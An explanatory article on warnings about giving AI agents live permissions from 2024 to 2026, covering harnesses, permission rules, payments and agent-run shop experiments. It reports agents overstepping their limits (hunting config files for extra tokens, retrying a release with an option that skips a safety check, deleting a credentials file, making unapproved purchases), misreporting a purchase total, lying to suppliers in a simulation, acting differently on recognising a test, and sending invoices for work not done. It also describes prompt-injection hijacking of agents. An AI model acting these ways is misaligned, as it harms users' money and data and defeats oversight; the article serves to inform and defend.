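# Warnings about giving unreliable AI agents real permissions, 2024 to 2026

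## What it means to give an AI agent permissions

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so that it can take a series of actions towards a goal. A user can ignore a chatbot's wrong answer, but an agent that makes a mistake may already have deleted a file, sent an email or charged a card. Since late 2024, AI companies have sold agents that work on live computers, accounts and databases. These include computer-use agents, which operate a screen, browser, mouse and keyboard as a person would, and coding agents, which edit software and run commands on a developer's machine or servers. Critics have warned for about as long that agents make too many mistakes, and report them too poorly, to have such access. The dispute is over permissions, meaning what the surrounding system lets an agent do, regardless of its instructions.

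### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text. Ordinary software around it, which engineers call the harness, turns some of that text into action. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, the coding agent of the AI company OpenAI. The harness sends the model a prompt that contains the user's request, some standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model replies with either a message to the user, which ends the turn, or a tool call, which is a request to run a particular tool with particular inputs. If the reply is a tool call, the harness runs the tool, adds the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model replies with a message. A single request from the user can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

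Suppose a developer types, "Customers can't log in since yesterday's update. Please fix it." The model first requests a search of the project's files for the login code, and the harness returns the matching lines. It then requests the contents of one file, followed by a run of the automated tests. One test fails, and its output points to a line that compares two times from different time zones. The model requests an edit to that line and another test run. The tests pass, and the model writes a message saying that the bug is gone.

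Each step in that sequence reaches the harness as a short piece of text, and a command to empty a database would arrive the same way as a command to read a file. If the model had concluded that old session records were causing the trouble, it could have sent a command to delete them, and a harness with database access and no rule against deletion would have run it.

*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a paper on building agents for companies, says that the model should propose actions and a control environment outside the model should authorise and execute them. Some systems have little such control. Michael and Roesner's *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reviews 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents. Its classification includes a category for designs with no known enforcement, which rely on the agent's best effort to follow the user's policy.

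### Where the access comes from

An agent usually inherits whatever access the user, or the user's machine, already has. People rarely list its permissions explicitly.

The simplest way to give an agent permissions is through a login session. Once a person signs in to a website, the browser stays signed in, and an agent controlling the browser works in the same session. Anthropic's *Simplify your browsing experience with Claude for Chrome* recommends the company's browser agent for work on pages that require a login, using the user's own permissions. How an agent reaches an account can matter as much as which account it uses. When Michael and Roesner tried ChatGPT in mid-2026, its ordinary chat mode needed approval to access Gmail, but its agent mode, which worked through a remote browser, did not.

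An access token is a string of characters that a program presents in place of a password, and whoever holds it can do whatever the token allows. Tokens are often stored in configuration files, where an agent can find them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case from the company's internal incident log in which an agent met a login error partway through a task and, without asking, began searching settings and configuration files for other tokens to try. Database credentials (the address and password of a database) are often stored in the same way, and a credential that allows writing lets its holder delete records as well as read them.

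Command-line access is broader than either. The command line is a text interface that lets a developer start almost any program, and an agent that can use it has roughly the powers of the user account it runs under, unless it is restricted. Codex has a command-line tool by default. Bolin notes that OpenAI's restrictions cover only this built-in tool, and that tools from outside suppliers must enforce their own limits.

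An agent with a user's payment details can make purchases as well as recommend them. *AC4A* (2026), a paper that proposes an access-control system for agents, gives the example of a user who asks for a good flight and may find that the agent has bought one. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* lists purchases, handling card data and permanent deletions among the actions that its browser agent may not take under any setting.

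In all these cases the agent can reach more than the task requires. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) uses three terms that help describe this gap. A person's *authority* is everything that person may access or bring about. A *grant* passes part of that authority to the agent, for one task and on stated conditions. An *approval* is an explicit yes to one sensitive operation. The developer with the login bug meant to grant access to the login code. If the agent runs in the developer's account, it has all of the developer's authority, which may include access to the customer database and the company's servers.

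### Production, backups and rollback

The harm an agent can do with excess access depends on which systems it can reach. A production system is the live system that customers use. Developers normally work on a separate copy, where mistakes do little harm, and move finished changes to production. This separation protects production only as long as the copy holds no credentials for it. Anthropic's incident log includes agents that attempted migrations, which are changes to a database's structure, on a production database. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites the best-known accident of this kind, in which an agent from the software company Replit destroyed more than 1,200 records in July 2025.

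A backup is a second copy of data, kept apart from the first so that someone can restore it. A backup made overnight does not include orders placed the next morning, and it gives little protection if the command that deletes the original can delete the backup too. A rollback returns a system to an earlier state that worked. This is usually easy for program code, because developers' tools keep every past version. Rolling back a database is harder because it also discards legitimate changes customers have made since then.

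A code freeze is a period in which a team agrees not to change its live software, for instance before a launch or over a holiday. The team may only announce the freeze, or it may set its systems to refuse changes. People tend to respect an announcement, but an agent may not, so the difference matters a good deal when an agent has access to the software.

An action is irreversible if undoing it is impossible or would take too much time or money. This depends on the circumstances as well as the command. A deleted customer table can be restored from a recent backup, but without one the data may be lost. Backups do not help with other actions, such as sending an email or leaking a password.

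### Why "do not touch production" is not a block

Suppose the developer adds "Do not touch production" to the request. This becomes part of the prompt, so it changes what the model is likely to propose but not what the harness will run. According to the documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the software enforces permission rules, while written instructions only shape what the model tries to do. A user can write rules that allow an action, deny it, or make the software ask before taking it. The software checks the "deny" rules first, so a narrow "allow" rule cannot override a broad "deny" rule. Taking the production password away from the agent is an even stronger block.

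Clear written instructions can help a great deal in keeping an agent within its scope. Qu and colleagues ran Claude Code on two versions of harmless tasks, identical except that one included a passage stating what the user had consented to. The agent went beyond its scope in none of the runs with the passage and in 17.1% of the runs without it. Qu and colleagues suspect that the agent was matching its actions to the wording instead of working out the boundary for itself.

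An instruction cannot guarantee what an agent will do. Often it is too vague. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of agents, gives the example "Handle my travel", which sets no spending limit and doesn't say whether the agent may buy a nonrefundable ticket. An agent can also lose an instruction partway through a task. The prompt grows with every tool call, and a model can take in only so much text at once. When a conversation nears that limit, Codex, for example, replaces it with a shorter version, which may leave the instruction out. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reported that Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, lost an inbox to an agent that no longer had the instruction to ask first. Even when the instruction is still in the prompt, a model may propose the forbidden action.

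Technical blocks can also be bypassed. A Claude Code rule that refuses any command beginning with "git push", which uploads code to a shared repository, misses the command if an option comes before "push". Anthropic's documentation warns that such rules are not a security boundary and points users to sandboxing, in which the operating system limits the files and network addresses a command can reach, regardless of how the model words the command. Lecture slides from UT Austin reduce the design of any permission system to two questions: what the agent can access and when it must ask for permission.

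Coding agents used to stop for the user's approval before most commands. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) notes that since 14 August 2026, new sessions on most Claude Code plans have defaulted to a mode in which another AI model reviews the actions. This reviewer can stop an action, which an instruction cannot, but it is also a model, and its judgement may vary from case to case. Users also may not know which kind of check is being used. When Michael and Roesner set a permission in the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval", the chatbot created an email draft without asking.

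### Three ways an agent can go wrong

An agent can get the facts wrong without being hostile or disobedient. In the login example, it might mistake the production database for the test copy and run its experiments there. Anthropic describes a user on a shared computing cluster who told an agent to "cancel my job." The agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it could have belonged to someone else.

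An outsider can hijack an agent by planting instructions in a web page, email or bug report, which enters the prompt as text alongside the user's own words. NIST, the US standards agency, calls this agent hijacking, a type of indirect prompt injection. For example, the report of the login bug might come from someone posing as a customer and include a line telling the agent to post the contents of the password file in a public comment. The agent may comply even if it is excellent at repairing login pages.

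An agent can also pursue its task beyond what the user allowed. Qu and colleagues gave agents a casual request to tidy a folder of five files. Two were rubbish, and one was an old settings file that held the only copy of the production credentials. Claude Code deleted all five, and the automatic check for success passed because the rubbish was gone. Three of the four agent products in that example destroyed the credentials. Qu and colleagues class this as a failure of authorisation, distinct from a lack of ability. Anthropic describes another agent that tried to release software, failed a safety check, and tried again with an option that skips the check. If that release had contained the login repair, customers could have logged in again and the developer might have noticed nothing. Zhou and Zhang make the general point that finishing a task does not show that the agent stayed within its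 authority.

The kinds of agent failure overlap. When a user asks an agent to "clean up old branches" and it deletes the team's shared copies as well as the user's own, the mistake can be described as either misreading the request or being overzealous. Official categories also differ a little. NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, from January 2026, separates hostile data, models that someone has tampered with, and harmful actions that occur with no hostile input. Anthropic adds models that pursue their own goals, which would also look to the user like an agent exceeding its permission.

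The distinction still matters because the remedies differ. A more capable model should make fewer errors, but it won't necessarily be better at staying within bounds, and its skill at getting around obstacles could make it worse. Evidence that agents now finish more of their tasks therefore addresses only part of the complaint.

### The warning and the reply

The simplest form of the warning is that agents should not be given access until they are reliable. Six security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom came close to saying this in May 2026. Their joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), says organisations should never give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and should use them only for low-risk tasks. Until security practices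 and standards mature, it says, organisations should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly. Yoav Shoham, a co-founder of AI21 Labs, similarly told Goldman that agents work best where mistakes have minor consequences.

The simplest reply is to limit the agent's access while keeping the benefit. Under least privilege, an old rule in security engineering, a program gets only the access its task needs. The same agencies recommend this at length, along with credentials that expire when the job is done, access that widens in stages, and a person's approval for actions that are hard to reverse. A single document can therefore contain both positions, and many people hold some of each.

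The expected damage from an agent is roughly the chance that it takes a bad action multiplied by the harm that action can do. Those who would wait to give agents permissions focus on the chance, which they think is too high or not measured well enough. Those who would limit agents' access accept that agents will sometimes go wrong, and try to keep the harm small.

The second approach is clearly right for repairing the login bug, because an agent can find and fix the fault on a copy of the code without access to the customer database. But *AC4A* concedes that access control can only keep an agent within its permissions, not make it choose the correct action within them. An agent that may spend $500 on flights can still book the wrong day. And sometimes the dangerous step is the job itself. Somebody has to put the repaired login page into production, and if the agent doesn't, a person must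 either check the work or trust the agent's report of it.

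## October 2024 to mid-2025: the first computer-use agents and the first warnings

On 22 October 2024 Anthropic gave developers a test version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a computer. The model receives a screenshot, counts how many pixels across and down the cursor has to move, and requests a click or some typing. Until then, developers had mostly built special tools for the model. In *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024), Anthropic instead promised general computer skills that would let an agent use the same software as people. Six companies, including Replit, had begun trying it on tasks with dozens and sometimes hundreds of steps. Anthropic did not supply the computer, as Willison pointed out in *Initial explorations of Anthropic's new Computer Use capability* (2024). Developers connected the model to their own machines and so chose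 what it could reach.

In its announcement, Anthropic called the feature "at times cumbersome and error-prone" and advised developers to begin with low-risk tasks. On OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer use, the model scored 14.9%, or 22.0% when it had more steps. People generally score 70–75%, according to Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model*. *Developing a computer use model* also describes two mishaps from the recording of the launch demonstrations. In one, the model stopped working on a coding task and looked at photos of Yellowstone National Park. In the other, it clicked the wrong thing and stopped a long screen recording, losing all the footage.

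Anthropic released the feature anyway, reasoning that it was better to meet the safety problems while models were too weak to cause a catastrophe. That is a fair argument about catastrophes, but it leaves early customers to bear the smaller losses. Anthropic's guide *Computer use* tells developers to keep the agent away from sensitive data and to have a person confirm any decision with real consequences.

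### The forecasts for 2025 and the launch of Operator

The heads of both leading companies expected much more within the year. On 5 January 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in *Reflections* (2025) that "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" that year and materially change what companies produce. Later that month Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described "virtual collaborators" that would write and test code, message colleagues and check in with their user every so often. He suspected a very strong version would arrive in 2025 but added "I'm not promising", The Decoder reported in *Anthropic CEO expects major AI breakthrough, plans to launch "virtual collaborators"*. People who later quoted the two forecasts often left out the hedges.

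On 23 January 2025, OpenAI released its own computer-use agent, Operator, to American subscribers on its $200-a-month plan. Operator worked in a remote browser, and OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) suggested using it to fill in forms or order groceries. Axios observed in *OpenAI's Operator agent clicks, types and buys for you* (2025) that every demonstration involved something people could already do easily without an agent.

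OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the safety report published with the product, describes a test of the model, without safeguards, on 100 tasks like those OpenAI expected from users. The model made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Eight were easy to reverse within a few minutes. The other five were harder to undo or possibly severe: an email to the wrong person, two bulk removals of email labels, a medication reminder with the wrong date and a wrong item in a food order. With only 100 tasks, the true rate of these worse errors could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 11%.

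The main remedy was to have Operator ask the user before taking any consequential action. On 607 test tasks, it asked in an average of 92% of the cases where it should have, and OpenAI estimated that confirmations cut the risk from mistakes by about 90%. That estimate seems to assume an attentive user. Confirmation doesn't protect someone who approves a medication reminder without checking the date. Willison's 2026 post on auto mode reports a much later study, published by Anthropic, in which only 13.6% of 1,053 paid testers refused the one clearly dangerous command mixed in with the usual requests for approval.

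In addition to requiring confirmations, OpenAI trained Operator to decline bank transactions and had it pause on email sites if the user looked away from the page. Within weeks of its launch, Operator still made a purchase that its user had not approved. When OpenAI offered the underlying model to developers in March 2025, it described the model as "not yet highly reliable" for automating tasks on a whole computer and recommended human oversight.

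Promoters of Manus, a Chinese agent that attracted great excitement the same month, billed it as the first fully autonomous general agent, but user tests then found unreliable performance and questionable results, according to Lazzaro's *Some AI agent customers say reality doesn't match the hype* (2025). The article also quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on how small errors compound. It reports a survey by the research firm CB Insights of just over 40 customers, nearly half of whom named reliability as a concern. The survey was small, but its respondents had used agents at work.

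The companies and their critics agreed more than one might expect about how well agents worked in early 2025, but the critics disagreed with each other about the underlying problem and therefore whether better models would solve it.

### Models that do not understand enough

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, predicted on 1 January 2025 that agents would be "endlessly hyped throughout 2025 but far from reliable", except possibly in very narrow uses. He listed this among his high-confidence predictions in *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, published three weeks before Operator appeared.

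Marcus gave his reasons in an essay two weeks later. He wrote that language models hallucinate, or state false things as though they were true, and that nobody had a principled way to stop it. An agent can then act on a false statement, such as one about which file is the backup. Marcus also thought that agents need common sense, sound reasoning and enough understanding of people's minds to work out what a user intends, which he considered long-standing weaknesses of language models. His example was a new ChatGPT feature for scheduling tasks, since scheduling is of little use unless it works reliably. The misdated medication reminder in OpenAI's report, published about a week later, is almost exactly the sort of failure he had in mind.

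Better models could resolve this objection. Marcus himself expected agents eventually to do a huge share of the world's knowledge work and be worth trillions of dollars, but he didn't think language models alone would be enough.

The prediction held up fairly well for 2025. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus counted 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions as correct, including this one. He was grading himself, and he had never specified how reliable an agent had to be. But Newport reached a similar verdict in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*. He gave the example of ChatGPT Agent, which absorbed Operator, spending 14 minutes failing to choose an item from a drop-down menu. Newport also wrote that no other kind of work had gained an equivalent of Claude Code or Codex, which makes software a large exception. Marcus's longer forecast, that agents would probably not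 fulfil their promise this decade outside narrow uses, looks less likely to hold, because agents became far more capable in 2026, especially at software, which is not a narrow use.

### Handing over control

In February 2025, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available AI models, published *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*. They were less concerned with how good AI agents' models were, and argued that risks to people grow as people give up more control. They set out five levels of autonomy, shown here with an invented example of a company that handles customer complaints.

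| Level | What the model controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does next | It summarises a complaint for an employee |
| Router | Which of several set paths the program takes | It sends the complaint to billing or to repairs |
| Tool call | How a function runs, including the tool and its inputs | It fills in the amount on a refund form |
| Multi-step agent | Which functions to run, when, and whether to continue | It looks up the order, issues a refund and writes to the customer |
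| Fully autonomous agent | The code itself, which it writes and runs | It writes a new program to refund everyone affected |

Mitchell and colleagues then examined how greater autonomy affects 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety. For accuracy, a model that only makes tool calls may pick the wrong tool. A multi-step agent can build further steps on that mistake, and a fully autonomous agent has no fixed limit on where the mistake may lead. Some benefits also grow with autonomy, such as saving people time. But they found no clear benefit in full autonomy and many foreseeable harms, so they recommended semi-autonomous systems in which people keep some control. They cited a false alarm in 1980, when American military computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way, and people discovered the error by checking other warning systems.

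The argument is based on a reading of earlier research and product marketing, with no measurements of harm at each level. The levels are also an incomplete guide to danger, because they rank agents by who decides and leave out what the agent can reach. A multi-step agent with one fixed tool for sending money could empty a bank account, while a coding agent that writes and runs its own programs on an empty, disconnected machine can do very little damage. The paper does mention the bank account, and it defines full autonomy as running code "beyond predefined constraints", which would exclude a well-sandboxed coding agent. Even so, a company could not judge from the level alone whether it was safe to connect the agent to its customer database.

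Better models would answer only part of this objection. They would make fewer mistakes, but Mitchell and colleagues point out that people are more likely to trust a system wrongly if it is right most of the time. If an agent errs on 10% of tasks and its user catches nine errors in ten, one task in a hundred goes wrong unnoticed. If a better agent errs on 1% of tasks but the user has stopped checking, the rate is the same. The better agent saves the user a lot of work but does not make the user any safer.

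### Access to everything

Meredith Whittaker, the president of the encrypted messaging service Signal, objected to the access an agent needs even when it works perfectly. At the SXSW conference in Austin on 7 March 2025, she said that agents had a "profound issue" with security and privacy, according to TechCrunch's report, *Signal President Meredith Whittaker calls out agentic AI as having 'profound' security and privacy issues*. She gave the example of an agent that finds a concert, books tickets, puts the date in the user's calendar and messages their friends. It would need access to the user's browser, credit card, calendar and messaging app. Whittaker compared this to root permission, which lets a program do anything on a computer.

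She added that the agent would probably have to read all this unencrypted. Signal's encryption protects messages as they travel between phones, but it can't hide them from a program the owner has allowed to read the screen. If the agent's model runs on a company's servers, the text may be sent there too.

A more capable model would not fix this, since even a flawless booking requires access to the same calendar and card. It could make the problem worse by persuading more people to grant that access. A different design would help, such as a calendar that shows the agent only which evenings are free. Whittaker's description fits some products better than others. Operator used a separate browser and asked users to enter their own passwords and card details, so it had nothing close to root permission, though it could also do much less than the agent in her example. By the end of 2025, Whittaker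 was also criticizing agents as unreliable. A summary by speckx, *Signal Leadership Warns of Security and Privacy Risks in Agentic AI Systems*, reports that she and her colleague Udbhav Tiwari told the Chaos Communication Congress, a hackers' conference, that agents become less reliable with each step of a task and that companies were switching them on without users' consent.

Broad access is even more dangerous when outsiders can influence the agent. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (16 June 2025), Willison named three things that together let an attacker steal data: access to private information, exposure to content the attacker may have written, and a way to send information out. An email assistant may have all three, because it reads private mail, anybody can write to it, and it can reply. A stranger's email enters the prompt beside the user's request, and a model cannot reliably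 tell which of the two it should follow.

Willison dismissed products that promise to block 95% of such attacks, because in web security "95% is very much a failing grade". An attacker can keep trying, and is more likely than not to succeed within 14 attempts if each has an independent 5% chance of getting through. When OpenAI launched Operator, it reported that a separate monitor had caught all but one of 77 attempted attacks, yet Willison's list of products with this kind of flaw includes Operator, dated February 2025. Vendors usually fixed such flaws quickly, but they could not protect users who combined tools from different suppliers. Willison advised those users to make sure no agent ever had all three ingredients at once.

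People still disagree about whether better models can make that advice unnecessary. Willison's August 2026 post describes a test that Anthropic commissioned from the firm Trajectory Labs. None of the 720 attempted attacks succeeded against Anthropic's newest models running in auto mode. This result is much stronger than anything available in 2025, and Trajectory Labs had withheld the 72 scenarios used from Anthropic, but a real attacker would look for a scenario outside that set. Willison said he would love to believe the problem was solved, but he asked for more independent confirmation and described an attack that he did not see how auto mode could stop. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, its current developer documentation, still warns that Claude sometimes follows commands on a web page that conflict with the user's instructions.

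## From February 2025: agents that spend their users' money

In February 2025 Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist, asked Operator to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered" and gave it a home address. Operator needed Fowler's logins to search the grocery delivery services, and those accounts had saved credit cards. It found eggs for $5.99 on Mercato, which had a $20 minimum order, and then moved to Instacart. Fowler walked away from the computer, and a few minutes later a credit card app alerted Fowler to a purchase.

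The Instacart eggs cost $13.19. Delivery, service fees, a tip, a priority fee and a bag brought the total to $31.43, Fowler wrote in *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (The Washington Post, 2025). Operator reported the purchase only after making it and gave the total as $19.68, probably because the checkout page obscured some of the fees.

Operator was supposed to ask for confirmation before buying anything. OpenAI told Fowler that Operator had made a mistake, and that the company was examining why it "occasionally" didn't ask. OpenAI promised stricter confirmation requirements and better detection of ambiguous requests, but gave no cause for the failure. Fowler wrote that Operator had broken out of its guardrails, which is probably too strong. OpenAI relied on the model to ask, and the company's tests before launch had shown that it sometimes didn't, so some unapproved purchases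 were to be expected.

### Why a wrong payment is hard to undo

The owner of a deleted file can restore it from a backup without anyone's consent, but getting money back usually requires a seller or a bank to agree. The bank will want to know whether the customer authorised the payment.

The legal definitions of "unauthorised" were not written with software agents in mind, and they fit agents badly. Under Regulation E, the American rule for debit cards and bank transfers, a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer starts it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it. The rule generally excludes transfers by a person the consumer gave the card or login to. Under Regulation Z, which covers credit cards, the answer depends on whether the person who used the card had actual, implied or apparent authority. Fowler had only asked Operator for a price, but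 he had given it the logins and the eggs arrived, so a bank could plausibly have called the purchase authorised.

A seller may also refuse to take the goods back. EU law lets buyers cancel most online purchases within 14 days, but not purchases of food that spoils quickly or hotel rooms booked for particular dates. US federal law gives buyers no general right to return something bought online.

A wrong purchase is harder to undo if it is noticed late. Fowler's card app sent an alert within minutes, but someone without alerts might not notice a wrong charge until the monthly statement, and by then they may have opened the parcel or let the free trial run out. The agent's report is a poor substitute for an alert, as the $19.68 total showed.

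### Where a purchase can go wrong

An agent that buys eggs has to interpret the request, choose a seller, pick an item, fill a cart, pay and report back, and it can make a mistake at any of these steps.

The request may be unclear about whether the user wants to buy anything. While Operator was on Mercato, Fowler had told it that it could add more eggs to check the final price. That gave it permission to fill a cart, and may have made it less clear whether Fowler wanted it to buy the eggs or only look. "Cheapest" is also ambiguous, since the eggs with the lowest price may cost more after delivery.

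In November 2025, Microsoft released Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market for studying how agents choose sellers. In its experiments, agents for 100 customers dealt with agents for 300 businesses, such as restaurants and home repair firms. The customers' agents strongly favoured whichever business made the first offer, so responding quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times as much advantage as offering better quality. Microsoft also had some businesses use fake credentials or hidden instructions. Hidden instructions could make several models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, send all their payments to the dishonest business, but Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every such attempt. These models are now old, and Anthropic's newest ones did well in the Trajectory Labs test of hidden instructions. But taking the first offer is a separate weakness that costs buyers money even when every seller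 is honest.

Fowler also asked Operator to find a cheaper internet plan, and it reported one at $13 a month. The page said "-$13", meaning $13 less than the current $68. When Fowler asked for the full price, Operator gave the right total and found in the small print that the price would rise by $16 after an introductory period.

An agent can buy the wrong quantity because of a minimum order or because a listing sells by the case. If a payment page freezes after the seller has taken the money, an agent that tries again may buy everything twice. Checkout pages also add fees, tips and membership offers, though Operator did decline Instacart's membership offer. When Princeton researchers tested agents for a study published in February 2026, incorrect charges were the most common violation.

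### A shop run by an agent

An agent that runs a shop both buys and sells, so its mistakes show up in the accounts. For about a month in early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, could search the web, keep notes, set prices, chat with customers and order stock by email. Andon Labs secretly acted as the wholesaler, and its staff stocked the shelves, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025).

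Claudius lost money. It lost the most on metal cubes, which had become a craze among the staff. It bought a lot of them and, without checking what they cost, priced them at a loss. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. For a time, it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. It also gave a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. When one of them pointed this out, Claudius announced it would end discount codes, but brought them back within days.

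Anthropic thought that better tools and instructions would fix many of these problems, and the second phase largely confirmed this. It used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, and expanded to New York and London. Claudius could now always see what it had paid for an item, and its instructions told it to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. Anthropic wrote in its second *Project Vend* report (2025) that weeks with a loss became rare. The tools and instructions changed at the same time as the models, so the improvement cannot be credited to the models alone. Anthropic also gave Claudius no means of payment, so that it would have to check with a person before buying.

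Adding an AI manager helped less. It cut discounts by about 80% but tripled refunds, and it approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic noted that the manager and Claudius ran on the same model and so shared many blind spots.

People could still talk the agents into bad decisions. Both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January until an employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such deals. Anthropic also let reporters at The Wall Street Journal try the system with a starting balance of $1,000. According to Futurism, the agent ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ran out of money. The reporters were trying to make it fail, and an agent in an ordinary office would probably face less of this, but anyone can write to an agent with a public email address.

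### Vending-Bench and the newest models

Andon Labs also compares models in a simulated version of the business, called *Vending-Bench 2*. An agent gets $500 and a vending machine and tries to end a simulated year with as much money as possible. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and pays a $2 daily fee. Some suppliers overcharge or switch the terms, deliveries run late, and customers demand refunds. A year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the score is the average final balance over several runs.

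Scores have risen quickly. Grok 4.3, a model from Elon Musk's AI company, finished with an average of $35, while its successor, Grok 4.7, averaged $10,537, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with about $15,515. By mid-November Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had reached $16,484, the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would earn about $63,000, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, so the best model reaches roughly a quarter of that.

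The best models have overcome some of the weaknesses that made the first shop fail. They work as steadily at the end of the year as at the start, and they find good prices by bargaining hard or changing suppliers. Newer models don't always do better. Claude Fable 5.2 is among the strongest models on most other tests, but it came twelfth here with $9,628. It recognised the simulation and recalled details from the paper that describes it. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap, placed small orders and overpaid for goods by about 40%. Andon Labs thinks caution explains only part of the poor score. A model that knows it is in a test may also behave differently with a real bank account.

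Some high scores also depended on conduct that would get a real owner into trouble. Claude Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that its old one had charged about a fifth less than it really had. GPT-6 Sol, which averaged $14,428, also lied to suppliers and kept goods that it had not paid for. Andon Labs counted a false price as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model had available at the time, or if the model's reasoning showed that it had made the number up. These results come from a simulation, a limitation that TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) pointed out for an earlier model that behaved similarly. They are still a warning against judging a purchasing agent by how much it saves.

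In December 2026 Andon Labs published *Make Me a Million-Bench*, a test with real money and real customers. Three leading models each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece and ran them for 77 hours. All 15 businesses lost money, for a total of $2,742.

| Model | Sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

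Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra came first by doing very little. It spent only $65 per business on advertising and read a rule about 24-hour delivery so literally that it turned away paying customers. Claude Fable 5.2 sold funeral programmes and permit reports for builders but spent more on advertising than it earned. Gemini 4 Neon promised customers things it didn't yet have and twice entered a made-up date of birth on a form.

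Most people would probably lose money too if they had only three days to make a new business profitable, so the size of the losses is more informative for someone deciding whether to give an agent a debit card. The worst business lost $503, about half its budget. The agents spent too much on advertising or passed up sales, which are ordinary business mistakes, and nothing like the metal cubes appears in the results.

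### The warnings and the industry's reply

Official and commercial warnings in 2025 and 2026 were mostly about who is responsible for an agent's purchases and whose interests it serves. The Consumer Bankers Association, an American trade group, asked how existing payment rules apply when an agent starts the payment. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority told businesses in March 2026 that they are responsible for what their AI agents do, much as they are for their employees. This helps shoppers misled by a seller's agent more than those whose own agent ordered the wrong thing.

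Lindsay Owens of the Groundwork Collaborative, an American advocacy group, warned in January 2026 that Google's plans for shopping through AI could help sellers charge some people more. Google denied this and said that it forbids sellers to show higher prices on Google than on their own sites. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over a browser agent that shopped in customers' Amazon accounts, complaining that the agent did not identify itself. Perplexity replied that an agent acting for a user should have the same rights as the user. If sellers win this dispute, they will have a say in which agents may buy from them, even when customers have authorised those agents.

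The payment industry has responded by restricting how an agent can pay. In April 2025 Visa and Mastercard announced systems that give an agent a substitute for the card number. The card company can tie the substitute to that agent and limit its use. Google followed in September with a scheme based on mandates, which are digitally signed records of what the user has agreed to. If anyone changes a mandate, its signature no longer matches. If the user is present, the mandate covers the exact items and price. If the agent will buy later on its own, the user signs the conditions in advance, such as two concert tickets for no more than $200.

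OpenAI took a simpler approach with Instant Checkout, a ChatGPT feature it launched the same month. ChatGPT suggested products, but the user pressed a "Buy" button and confirmed the order, shipping and payment details, according to Fortune's *OpenAI rolls out purchases direct from ChatGPT in a radical shift* (2025).

| Control | What it prevents | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Spending cap | Any purchase above the limit | Wrong purchases below the limit, and a series of small ones if the cap applies to each purchase separately |
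| Single-use card | Repeat charges and later use of a stolen number | A wrong first purchase |
| Signed mandate | Changes to the order after signing, and disputes about what the user signed | A bad choice that meets the signed conditions |
| Confirmation screen | Purchases the user never wanted | Errors that the screen doesn't show or the user doesn't notice |

Only some of these controls would have stopped Fowler's egg order. A $20 cap would have blocked it, but a $50 cap, which many people would choose for groceries, would not. A single-use card would have let the purchase through. So would a mandate for "the cheapest eggs, up to $35", which might also have made the charge harder to dispute because the bank would have had a signed record. The confirmation screen would have worked best, if the payment could not proceed without it and the seller supplied the price. If Operator had written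 the confirmation, it might have asked Fowler to approve $19.68.

All four controls cover money going out through a payment system, but an agent can create debts and disputes in other ways. In September 2026 Bottleneck Labs gave seven agents $300 each, an unlocked computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. One agent, running Qwen 3.8, sent strangers invoices totalling $12,431 for work it had not done, according to Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026). Bottleneck Labs immediately voided all the invoices. A spending cap would not have stopped this, because the agent was asking for money.

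### The bill for the agent itself

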